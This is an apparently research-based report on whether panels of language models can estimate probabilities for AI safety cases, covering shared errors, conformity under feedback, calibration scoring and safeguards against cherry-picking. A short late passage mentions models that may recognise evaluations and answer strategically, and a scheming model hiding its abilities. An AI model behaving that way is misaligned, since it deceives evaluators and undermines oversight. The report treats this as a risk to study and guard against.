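The average of a panel's answers is more accurate than a typical panellist's answer only if the panellists make different mistakes. Copies of one language model have the same training and usually read the same evidence, so they may all be wrong in the same direction, which makes their agreement weak evidence that they are right.

Researchers have measured shared error mainly on exam questions, labelling tasks and forecasts with known answers. The experiments on personas come from work on cyber risk models. None of these studies used a safety case.

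### Why averaging needs different mistakes

Suppose two panellists put the probability of a timely shutdown at 60% and 80%, and the company does shut its system down in time. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, or 0.10 on average. Their average answer of 70% has a squared error of 0.09, so averaging their answers reduces the error by 0.01. If both had answered 70%, averaging would not have reduced the error.

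Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, give the general rule, which dates from 1994:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the panellists − average squared distance of their answers from the average.

The last term measures disagreement, but random disagreement doesn't make the panel's average more accurate. At a higher temperature, the same two panellists might answer 50% and 90%. Their average is still 70%. The disagreement rises from 0.01 to 0.04, but their average squared error rises by the same amount, from 0.10 to 0.13.

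### The effective size of a panel

The correlation between two panellists' errors, ρ, is 0 if one panellist's errors are no guide to the other's, and 1 if their errors rise and fall together from question to question. If n panellists have equally variable errors and every pair has the same correlation, their average is as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent panellists. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applies this formula, which the statistician Leslie Kish published in 1965, to panels of language models. It follows from the variance of an average. If each error has variance σ², the average of n independent errors has variance σ²/n. Correlation multiplies this by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, because each panellist now shares part of their error with n − 1 others.

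With ρ = 0.8, a panel of 50 has an effective size of 50/40.2, or about 1.24 independent panellists. A panel of five has an effective size of 1.19, and no panel can exceed 1/ρ, or 1.25. Barrett and colleagues ran their panel of 50 ten times on each defeater. If ρ were 0.8 across all 500 answers, the nine extra runs would have raised the effective size by less than 0.01.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the formula gives the exact gain in precision only if the panellists' errors have equal variances. The formula also ignores constant errors, because a correlation measures only how errors vary around their mean. If every panellist overstates every probability by 10 points and otherwise errs independently, ρ is 0 and the effective size is 50, but the average is 10 points too high.

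### How much error models share

Kohli showed nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer for each pair was the majority view of 100 people. The models' majority answer was right 72.0% of the time, while the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. If the models had made errors at the same individual rates but independently, their majority answer would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine models gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time.

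Harder items explained at most about a third of the shortfall on any of Kohli's datasets. Better ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of it, even with access to the correct answers. A different weighting formula would therefore probably do little for a panel whose members share most of their errors. Kohli's human annotators also shared errors, but less than the models did, with effective sizes between 4.0 and 5.8.

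*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) applied the same formula to ten models that judged chatbot responses, and *SynthAVE* (2026) applied it to 21 combinations of model and prompt that checked labels for online shops.

| Task | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Which chatbot response is better | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
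| Labels for products | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

In *SynthAVE*, the average correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. At those values, 50 judges from one family would be equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and five judges from five families to 2.1. These figures are for right-or-wrong votes, so they are only a rough guide to a panel that estimates probabilities.

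Using models from different companies removes less shared error than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this agreement may occur because certain wrong answers are more tempting than others.

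Their regression for the first set implies that when two models of average accuracy are both wrong, they agree about 60% of the time if they come from different companies and about 62% of the time if they come from the same one. The figure rises to about 74% for two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. A developer who picks the best model from each of three companies may therefore get less variety than expected.

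### Shared error in forecasts

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave probabilities for 568 Metaculus questions that had already resolved. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula, the three models would be worth only 1.2 independent forecasters.

But the correlation of 0.77 exaggerates how much misjudgement the models share. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1, so all forecasters' errors on a question include the same element of chance. Suppose every event has a true probability of 50%, and two forecasters miss it by independent amounts with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Chance in the outcome adds 0.25 to the variance of each forecaster's error, and misjudgement adds 0.01. The errors then have a correlation of 0.25/0.26, or about 0.96, even though the misjudgements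 are independent. Spiro contrasts the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but those come from earlier research on different questions.

More usefully, Spiro found that all three models overestimated the probability of "yes", by an average of 7, 12 and 14 percentage points, so averaging their forecasts would leave an error of about 11 points. The leaf claims of a safety case usually state that something will go right, so a panel that leans towards "yes" would overestimate their probabilities. An organiser could ask half the panellists for the probability that the claim is false and subtract their answers from 100%, so that a constant lean would cancel out in the average. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and newer models may lean less.

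Aitchison and colleagues looked for the best way to combine forecasts from five models on 113 Metaculus questions. They scored 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among the models. The best mix had two forecasts from an open model trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was the third most accurate model on its own, but its forecasts differed most from those of the other leading models. Leaving it out lowered the score by 1.7 points on a scale where answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1 points.

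Aitchison and colleagues stress that the best mix never drew every forecast from one model, but their limit of three forecasts per model ruled that out. They also chose the best mix and scored it on the same questions, which makes it look better than it is. The comparison between Grok and the others is more informative because it shows that a model can add a lot to a panel without being the most accurate member.

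### Personas and base models

An organiser can vary a panel by changing either the persona or the base model. In the repeated ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz found that first-round estimates differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points between personas on the same model, and by 4.8 points between models given the same persona. Some of the 2.4 points may be random variation, since a persona can give a different answer when asked twice.

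They also repeated the malware workshop with five identical "superforecaster" personas, whose prompt emphasised careful reasoning about probabilities instead of a security job. The panel's estimates changed by 3.0 points on average with GPT-5.1 and 1.9 with Claude Opus 4.1, and the direction depended on the model. The two human panels in the original workshop had differed by 16.6 points.

These results suggest that job titles add little variety, though they don't show which personas are more accurate. A model prompted to answer as a malware analyst doesn't gain ten years of cases that the other panellists haven't seen. Murray and colleagues likewise found that their five personas differed less from one another than their nine human experts did. They could not tell whether the personas had good reason to agree or merely lacked diversity.

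### Whether another round helps

Feedback brought personas on the same model much closer together. In the ransomware study, the average gap between them fell from 2.4 points to 0.5, while the gap between base models only fell from 4.8 to 4.4. If the panellists had converged because better arguments persuaded them, the GPT-5.1 and Opus panels should also have moved towards each other, since they had the same evidence. However, neither panel saw the other's answers, so the gap might have closed in a mixed panel.

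About half of the LLM panellists' explanations cited the panel's average or the feedback. Half the explanations came from the first round, before there was any feedback on that question, so nearly every second-round explanation must have cited one or the other. Human experts almost never mentioned the average, but their estimates converged too.

Convergence doesn't show whether the estimates improved. Murray and colleagues give no figures for the early trial in which a second round made no significant difference, so the trial may have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

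In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) ran a larger test on 202 Metaculus questions. Models in groups of three made forecasts, read each other's forecasts and reasoning, and then forecast again. The table gives the log loss, which is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed, so lower is better.

| Group | Information | First round | Second round | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
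| Three different models | The same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Three different models | A different part for each | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Three copies of one model | The same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Three copies of one model | A different part for each | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Feedback improved the mixed groups by about 4%, while groups of copies got slightly worse, though this could be chance. The one significant result is also fragile, because the usual correction for four comparisons would require a p-value below 0.0125.

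*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) reports a second experiment with the same pattern, in which groups of three small models exchanged short messages until they agreed. The groups estimated the number of disks in a jar, rated research papers and forecast the 2026 football World Cup. In mixed groups, made up of different models, the agreed answer was more accurate than the average of the group's first answers on all three tasks. On the World Cup, the mixed groups' combined forecast was more accurate than the average of the independent forecasts in 31 of 44 cases. Groups made up of copies of one model did only the disk and paper tasks, and their agreed answers were no more accurate than the average of their first answers.

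A single model still beat the mixed groups on each of these tasks. Gemini was best on the disks and the football, and Claude was best on the papers. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which model to trust. A developer assessing a claim about a future shutdown wouldn't know either, and would have no outcome to check the models' answers against afterwards.

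In the disk experiment, mixed groups that saw only each other's numbers improved less than those that could talk. The Arcadia Impact program sends numbers without reasons to copies of a single model, the combination these experiments support least. Personas might make copies behave a little more like different models, but neither experiment tested this.

### Following the majority

Some panellists would change their answers in a second round even if they saw no feedback. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with five copies of GPT-4o on difficult multiple-choice questions. When the copies disagreed, each one answered again under three conditions: alone, with the others' answers, and with the others' answers and reasoning.

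On their own, the copies changed 37% of their answers. When they could see each other's choices, they switched 29% of the answers they had kept on their own to another copy's answer. Of these 960 switches, 349 were from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong and 316 from one wrong answer to another.

Over all 4,900 questions, the majority was right 77.35% of the time whether the copies reconsidered alone or after reading each other's reasoning. The exchange corrected 107 majority answers, made another 107 wrong, and used 57% more tokens. In a study of LLM panels, a comparison of only the first and second rounds would include any improvement that comes from asking twice in the apparent effect of feedback. An organiser could avoid this mistake by asking a second panel to reconsider without feedback.

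Hao and colleagues also varied how many of a copy's four peers appeared to have the right answer. The copy answered correctly 14% of the time when one peer appeared to be right, 61% when two did, and 89% when three did. A lone panellist with the correct answer would therefore rarely persuade the others.

More rounds may not help either. *Debate or Vote* (2025) models a debate as a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its current value, like a gambler's wealth in a fair game. On this model, debate changes individual answers but leaves the expected accuracy the same. The paper also reports the average accuracy of small Qwen models over five rounds. Accuracy rose slightly on common-sense questions, from 82% to 83%, but did worse than the martingale model predicts in arithmetic, where it fell from 54% to 49%, and in formal logic, where it fell from 49% to 40%.

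A panellist that joins the majority may still hold information that supports its first answer. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined four models' activations, the numbers a model computes while it produces an answer. After giving in to the majority, the models still represented the premise behind their original answer. The experiment also suggests that a record of earlier answers can make a model much less likely to give in. One small model, Qwen3.5-4B, gave in 8% of the time when it could see its earlier answer and 89% of the time when the researchers hid it.

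In most of these experiments, panellists had to choose between fixed answers. A panellist who estimates a probability can move partway towards the group, so conformity rates may differ in a Delphi panel.

### The $165,000 ransom

In the ransomware study, one panellist moved towards a mistaken majority on the ambiguous question about the average ransom. Most panellists started from $165,000, the average over all successful attacks, instead of the intended $550,000, the average among victims who pay.

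These were the first-round estimates for attackers with the least capable AI system, in thousands of dollars:

| Persona | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive security specialist | 560 | 575 |
| Malware analyst | 180 | 175 |
| AI security researcher | 180 | 180 |
| Threat intelligence analyst | 171 | 170 |
| Compliance officer | 180 | 170 |

The same persona chose the intended reading on both models. This could be a coincidence, since two panellists, one picked at random from each panel, would share a persona one time in five.

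The mediator told the Opus panel that the estimates ranged from $170,000 to $575,000, with a mean of $254,000. The security specialist then cut its estimate to $275,000 and explained, "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom." If the other four kept their estimates, the panel's mean fell to $194,000, further from the intended $550,000. The standard deviation also fell, from about $160,000 to about $41,000, which would have made the panel look much more certain.

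On the GPT-5.1 panel, the security specialist kept its high estimate and wrote, correctly, that the others had probably mixed the size of the ransom with the probability of payment. At least one GPT-5.1 panellist had explained in writing how it got from $550,000 to $165,000. The Opus panellists' explanations mentioned only things like modest increases, so the feedback could not resolve a misunderstanding that nobody had written down. An organiser could require each panellist to state its starting figure and what that figure measures.

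Lorenz and Fritz's clearer wording removed the misreading, but the models' estimates still differed. For attackers with the most capable AI, the first-round median was $700,000 for GPT-5.1 and $1 million for Opus, compared with $750,000 for the human experts.

With the original wording, the Opus median for the most capable AI was $575,000, which is closer to the human figure than $1 million is. The panel started too low but then raised its estimate so steeply that the two differences partly cancelled. Anyone comparing the panels only at that level would have concluded that the ambiguous question worked better.

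### Spread as a measure of uncertainty

The spread of a panel's answers measures how much the panellists differ, so it leaves out any error they share. Suppose each panellist's errors have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and the correlation between any two panellists' errors is 0.8. The standard deviation of their answers to a single question would then be about 9 points (20 × √0.2). The Arcadia Impact program stops when this figure is below 10 points, so it would usually treat the first round as agreement.

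An assessor who treated the 50 answers as independent would calculate a standard error of 1.3 points (9/√50). The true standard error would be about 18 points (20/√1.24). Running the panel again would not reveal the difference if every run had the same shared error.

Feedback makes the final spread even less informative. In the ransomware study, the gap between personas fell by about four-fifths from the first round to the second, although the panellists had received no new evidence. Lorenz and Fritz conclude that the first-round spread and the disagreement between base models are better signals of uncertainty than the final spread. In the first round, panellists cannot yet follow each other, so different readings of the question are still visible. Comparing base models can reveal errors that come from one model's training and that all its personas may share.

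Neither the first-round spread nor a comparison of the two base models is enough by itself. In the ransom case, the spread was a clear warning, because one estimate on each panel was about three times as high as the others. Comparing the models would have given no warning, since their medians were $180,000 and $175,000. But the comparison was very informative for the number of attackers with the most capable AI, where Opus's median was more than six times GPT-5.1's.

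The first-round spread also depends on the model. On Lorenz and Fritz's measure of the differences within a panel, GPT-5.1 scored 0.10, Opus 0.49 and the human experts 0.73. The sevenfold difference between GPT-5.1 and the humans does not mean that GPT-5.1 had seven times as much reason for confidence. An assessor can use the spread to find the questions on which a particular panel disagrees most, but not to set the width of an error bar.

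For the shutdown claim, a developer could run separate panels on at least two base models and publish every first-round answer alongside the final ones. A small gap between the panels would not rule out an error that both share. In the ransomware study, the average gap between base models was still 4.4 points after feedback, about six times the 0.7 points of doubt allowed for each component of the seven-day claim, though estimates near 100% would probably be closer together.

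## Calibration checks before a panel's numbers are used

Roger Cooke's classical model is a way to decide how much to trust each member of a panel. Panellists answer the questions of interest along with seed questions, whose answers only the assessor knows. The assessor then gives more weight to the panellists who did well on the seed questions. The Arcadia Impact program instead gives more weight to panellists whose answers stay steady, whether or not those answers are right. None of the three LLM pipelines used Cooke's weights, although Lorenz and Fritz pooled their ice-sheet estimates with the equal-weight version of his model.

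### The calibration and information scores

In the usual form of the model, a panellist estimates the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for each unknown quantity. These divide the scale into four intervals, which should contain the true values 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

The calibration score compares these percentages with where the true values actually fell. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, give the formula

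r = 2M × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)].

M is the number of seed questions, the s values are the observed fractions, and the p values are the expected ones. If the fractions match exactly, r is zero. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated panellist would get an r at least this large by chance. Higher scores are better, unlike with the expected calibration error, and analysts often treat a score below 0.05 as poor.

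A panellist could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke added an information score, which is higher when the estimates are more concentrated. The information score has the same form as the sum in brackets, but compares the four expected percentages with the share of the scale that each interval covers. A panellist's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. The assessor can also give no weight to panellists whose calibration score falls below a chosen cutoff.

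Suppose two LLM panellists, A and B, answer ten seed questions about percentages. For every question, A answers 30, 50 and 70, and B answers 40, 50 and 60.

| | Panellist A | Panellist B |
|---|---|---|
| True values in the four intervals | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.0018 |
| Information score | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| Product of the scores | 0.46 | 0.002 |
| Share of the weight | 99.5% | 0.5% |

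B's ranges are half as wide as A's, which doubles its information score, but they contain only four of the ten true values. A gets almost all the weight because calibration scores can differ by a factor of hundreds or more, while information scores rarely differ by more than a factor of a few. B's overconfidence is realistic for a language model, since the panellists' ranges on the cyber benchmarks also missed many true values.

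Small differences in the calibration score mean little. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who give the same answers to ten questions, except that one expert's median is exactly right four times. The formula counts an exact hit as falling below the median, so the counts of true values in the four intervals set by her quantiles are 1, 6, 2 and 1, and her score is 0.39 instead of 0.83.

A check with ten questions can also fail to detect serious overconfidence. A panellist whose 90% ranges contain only six of ten true values, with two values below the ranges and two above, can score 0.10 and pass. With 20 questions and the same proportions, the score is 0.006.

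### Performance weights on new questions

Most human experts do badly on these tests. Hanea and Nane report that 73% of 322 experts in studies before 2006 had calibration scores below 0.05. In an article on 33 later studies, Colson and Cooke report that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate, their term for well calibrated. Combining the experts' estimates helps a great deal, even with equal weights, but researchers disagree about how much Cooke's weights add.

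Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared the two kinds of weights in the same 33 studies. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 32 of them on the product of calibration and information. But Colson and Cooke had set and tested the weights on the same seed questions. For a fairer test, they set the weights on 80% of each study's seed questions, scored the result on the remaining 20%, and averaged over every such split. Performance weights then scored higher in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about one time in a thousand if the methods were equally good. Their typical advantage fell from a factor of 3.4 to 1.4.

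The gain came from more concentrated estimates. On the held-out questions, performance weights gave about twice the information score of equal weights, but only about three-quarters of the calibration score. Colson and Cooke consider that loss small, since calibration scores often vary by factors of thousands within a panel. A narrower range that is slightly more often wrong may help someone planning a budget, but it is less attractive in a safety case, where an assessor checking a safety threshold has more to lose from overconfidence.

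Colson and Cooke report that earlier critics found weaker results. Robert Clemen left out one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the missing question. Performance weights won in 9 of 14 studies, but chance alone would produce at least 9 wins about one time in five. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but no significant difference when they expanded the set to 40.

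Cooke objects that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails, their records are equally good, so each gets half the weight and their combined estimate is 50%. If an analyst removes one tail to use as the test, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second. The combined estimate for tails falls to 32%, and the analyst then tests it on a tail. If the analyst removes a head instead, the estimate for heads falls by the same amount. The objection is sound, but Cooke is defending a model he invented, and the main test uses the model's own scores. An outside replication with other measures of accuracy would be more convincing.

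Colson and Cooke found that the weights' advantage on held-out questions was larger in studies whose best expert was well calibrated, while the number of experts made no clear difference. This suggests that the weights would help little on a panel of 50 copies of one language model, because the copies would probably get similar scores. The weights may be more useful for choosing between base models, since these differ more than personas do.

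### Seed questions for a language model

A seed question is useless if the panellist already knows the answer. Analysts who work with human experts often take seed questions from unpublished reports. This is even more important with a language model, which may reproduce a published figure that few specialists would remember. The developer's incident logs would be a good source. The assessor would have to keep the answers out of the briefing documents and, if panellists can search the web, off the internet.

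Keeping the questions secret conflicts with Hanea and Nane's recommendation that analysts publish all their questions so that others can check the study. But once the answers are public, any model trained later may have them in its training data. An assessor could publish the scores straight away but show the questions only to an independent auditor while the questions are still in use.

Hanea and Nane prefer seed questions that ask for predictions about the same subject as the real questions, and they rank questions about past facts from a neighbouring subject last. For the detection claim, an assessor could ask how many of next month's 40 unannounced test attacks the monitoring staff will flag within a day. Close matches for the shutdown claim are harder to find. Unannounced drills at other AI companies would be close, but product recalls in other industries are a neighbouring subject at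 best. Jackson and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models were biased towards contexts that their training data cover well. A panel's good score on ransomware questions is therefore weak evidence that its estimates will be good for attacks that nobody has yet described.

The seed questions should also have the same format as the real ones. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at estimating how quantities depend on each other. If the same is true of language models, an assessor who wants to use a panel for a Bayesian network needs seed questions about conditional probabilities, because a good record on single quantities may not carry over.

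The shutdown claim doesn't fit the model's usual question format because it needs the probability of a single event. Cooke proposed a version of the model for events, but analysts have rarely used it and it needs many more seed questions. The assessor could instead ask for a frequency, such as how many of 40 companies would complete a shutdown in time.

This works badly near the ends of the scale, where a safety case needs it most. In an example from Hanea and Nane, an expert expects one of ten coral reefs to become diseased. The only lower number she can give is zero, and setting her 5th percentile there implies a 5% chance of fewer than zero diseased reefs. A panellist who expects 40 out of 40 companies to shut down in time has the same problem at the top of the scale. Seed questions with answers around 50% would avoid the problem, but they wouldn't test the panel's judgement near 99%.

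An LLM panel can answer 500 seed questions in an afternoon, far more than a panel of human experts could. For human panels, Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seed questions for a study with up to 35 real ones, and they say that 100 would not be feasible in practice. However, it is hard for the assessor to find 500 relevant questions with known answers that the model hasn't seen.

### Why 99.3% takes 427 cases

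Barrett and colleagues found that each of the seven components in their fragment needs a probability of about 99.3% for the whole to reach 95%. To check whether a panel's 99.3% estimates deserve that confidence, an assessor could collect many claims that received such estimates and count how many proved false. If claims of this kind fail 0.7% of the time, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent cases is 0.993ⁿ. The assessor can reject a failure rate of 0.7% or more with 95% confidence once this chance is below 5%:

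n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.993) ≈ 426.5, so 427 cases.

The number rises quickly as the required failure rate falls:

| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.7% | 427 |
| 0.07% | 4,279 |

The last row is for a safety case with 70 components instead of seven. If one case fails, the assessor needs 676 cases instead of 427 to rule out a rate of 0.7%.

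A panel could easily fail this test even if its estimates were good enough. If the true failure rate were 0.5%, well below the limit, the chance of 427 cases without a failure would be only about 12%. At a true rate of 0.1%, that chance would be 65%.

The cases also have to be independent. Suppose 20 companies each run 50 shutdown drills. That makes 1,000 cases, but drills at the same company involve the same executives and protocol. If the outcomes within a company have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 drills are equivalent to about 170 independent ones, by the same formula used for a panel's effective size. Calibration on drills also may not carry over to real shutdowns.

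Such a collection of cases is unlikely to exist soon for decisions by AI companies. A developer can still be highly confident in a claim if there are strong reasons for it other than a record of successes, as in aircraft certification. But those reasons belong in the argument, where a reader can examine them, and a panel's estimate of 99.3% can't replace them.

### What recalibration can repair

Cooke's weights leave each panellist's answers unchanged. Colson and Cooke prefer the term "statistical accuracy" to "calibration" because engineers tended to assume that analysts were adjusting the experts' judgements, as one adjusts the scale of an instrument. Recalibration does adjust the judgements, so if only 80% of the claims a panel previously put at 90% came true, the assessor treats its next 90% as 80%. For seven independent components at 90%, this lowers the joint probability from 48% to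 21%.

Recalibration works for errors that depend only on the stated number, such as a constant lean towards "yes" or a pull towards 50%. It can also correct ranges that are too narrow. If a panel's 90% ranges have contained only 60% of past true values, the assessor can widen new ranges by the factor that would have raised that share to 90%. Both corrections assume that the new questions resemble the old ones and that the base model is the same, so a developer who moves to a newer model has to collect a new record.

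Recalibration can't help a panel that gives similar probabilities to strong and weak claims. The Arcadia Impact panel gave seven very different defeaters probabilities between 62% and 73%. If defeaters with such estimates held half the time, recalibration would move all seven to around 50%, and the developer would still not know which to investigate first. On Lorenz and Fritz's benchmarks, perfect recalibration would have improved the leading models' Brier score only from about 0.129 to 0.123.

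This method also can't correct for a misread question. The misreading of the average ransom came from one ambiguous question, and nobody could have predicted it from a record of past errors.

The correction becomes a guess for probabilities near 100%. Suppose a panel gave 20 past claims probabilities above 99%, and all 20 turned out to be true. At 95% confidence, that record is compatible with as few as 86% of such claims being true. The assessor could draw the correction curve almost anywhere between 86% and 100%, and that choice would largely decide whether the safety case met its target.

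Correcting answers one at a time can also make them inconsistent. Suppose a panel gives a shutdown an 80% chance of succeeding and a 20% chance of failing. If the correction based on the past record lowers 80% to 70% but leaves 20% unchanged, the two probabilities add up to only 90%. The assessor should therefore test the original answers for coherence and treat success and failure symmetrically when fitting the correction curve.

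### A protocol for one component

An assessor could combine these checks into a sequence for a single leaf claim. The sequence as a whole is a proposal. Researchers have tried most of the steps separately, but none of their tests used a leaf claim from a safety case.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| 1. Fix the event, the deadline and who will decide what happened | Partly tested: rewording removed a misreading in the ransomware study |
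| 2. Score each base model on seed questions | Tested with human experts; a proposal for LLM panels |
| 3. Put the question to at least two base models and keep every first-round answer | Tested on cyber risk estimates |
| 4. Vary the wording, and ask about failure as well as success | Tested on forecasting questions |
| 5. Remove the evidence, one item at a time | Tested on cyber benchmarks |
| 6. Check the answer against estimates for related claims | Tested on forecasts and constructed problems |
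| 7. Have human experts review the disagreements | A proposal |

"Tested" here means that the step revealed something about the estimates, not that a panel that passes is accurate. The nearest precedent for the last step is the SaferAI study, in which a cybersecurity expert checked all the values for plausibility. The study did not measure whether this check made the values more accurate.

The protocol might work like this for the shutdown claim, using invented numbers. The assessor runs a panel on each of two base models that did about equally well on the seed questions. Panel A gives an 88% chance that the company shuts its system down within a day, and panel B gives 74%. The assessor also asks for the chance that the company fails to do so, and A gives 20% and B gives 27%. B's two answers add up to 101%, but A's add up to 108%, so the wording alone moves A's estimate by 8 points.

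The assessor then removes the report of the successful drill. The estimates fall to 87% and 72%, so the drill contributed almost nothing to the panels' confidence. This gives a rough value for P(C), the probability of the claim before the evidence, which the assessor needs to calculate the weight of the evidence.

With several items of evidence, the assessor should also remove them in combination. Barrett and colleagues give a formula from Bloomfield and Rushby for what a second item adds to the first:

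P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁).

If the panel gives 76% with the drill report alone and 91% after also reading that the same executives once withdrew a profitable product, the second estimate is about 1.2 times the first. Two reports of the same drill could each seem worthless when removed one at a time, because the other still supplies the same information.

A human reviewer reads the first-round explanations to find out why the two panels disagree. Most of panel A assumed that the head of safety can order a shutdown alone, while most of panel B assumed that the board has to approve it. The company's rules require board approval. The assessor adds this fact to the question and runs both panels again, and they now give 76% and 73%.

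Both figures are far below 99.3%, so the developer can't use them to meet a 95% target. But the exercise revealed a specific weakness that the board can address. Giving the head of safety the power to act alone would make the claim more likely to be true, which is worth more than a better estimate of the old probability. At the prices of the ransomware study, running two wordings, each with and without the drill report, would cost about $7 for both GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. Most of the cost would be the reviewer's time.

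When all the panels agree, the reviewer has nothing to investigate, even though the panels may share an error. The assessor could also give the reviewer a random sample of the components on which the panels agreed, to help catch such errors.

### Who chooses the model, the evidence and the prompt

A developer who wants to deploy a system can influence a panel's estimate in many ways without making up a number. Suppose the developer ran a panel ten times on the same defeater and reported only the most favourable result. If the panel were as variable as Arcadia Impact's, that result would on average be 6 to 11 percentage points better than the mean. Trying several prompts and base models would give the developer more results to choose from.

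Committing to the method in advance removes much of this freedom. In Cooke's approach, experts and organisers agree on the rule for combining answers before they know the result. An assessor could go further and deposit the questions, prompts, model versions and number of runs with a third party before the first run, then publish every result. The assessor should choose the base model using the seed questions, because they don't show which model will give answers more favourable to the safety case.

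Advance commitment doesn't help if the evidence is selective. Barrett and colleagues recommend that outsiders search for defeaters, explicitly to find flaws in the developer's reasoning. They would need the right to request documents, since the developer is unlikely to have included the most damaging ones in the package it prepared.

A developer might also use its own model to judge its own safety case. Jackson and colleagues call this kind of problem epistemic circularity, because the instrument that estimates the risk has the same architecture as the system under assessment. They add that more capable models may recognise when they are part of an evaluation and give biased or strategic answers. The Arcadia Impact panel assigned a probability of only 19% to the defeater that a scheming model may hide its abilities. That figure may well be reasonable, but a language model shouldn't be the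 only judge of whether language models deceive their evaluators.

Using a competitor's model would reduce the conflict of interest but might mean sending confidential safety documents to the competitor. An independent assessor could avoid this by running openly available models, such as GLM-5 or Kimi K2.5, on its own computers.

The assessor can have a conflict of interest too. Jackson and colleagues report that participants in a workshop on AI risk modelling thought the same organisation should not both provide services to a developer and later audit it. Some participants wanted developers to produce the first version of a risk model and outsiders to challenge it with independent information. For a panel, the developer would run it first, and an outside assessor would then repeat the run with other base models and its own evidence.

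### Acceptance in 2026

The workshop included 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance, and Jackson and colleagues published their account of it in 2026. Some participants worried that nobody had validated LLM-simulated experts, but there was also a strong desire to find out whether the method works, because human experts are scarce and expensive. Several people who wrote the account also worked on the SaferAI study, so they had an interest in the method. The discussion was about risk models rather than safety cases.

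Jackson and colleagues also warn that policymakers may distrust a language model's estimate even if it is as good as a human expert's, because software lacks the expert's institutional standing. They suggest combining models with human oversight. They list the validity of LLM-simulated experts as a research priority, and consider comparing base models more important than comparing prompts.

All the uses of LLM-simulated experts that they describe come from research papers. They name no developer, standards body or regulator that relies on such a panel for a safety decision, though a company could be using one privately. In February 2025, Barrett and colleagues knew of no standard guidelines for assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases by any method, and recommended developing them.

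Existing rules neither require LLM panels nor clearly exclude them. The Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act calls for developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but doesn't define the term. Jackson and colleagues say there is no consensus on what it means. A developer who submitted a panel's estimates under the Code would itself have to justify the method.
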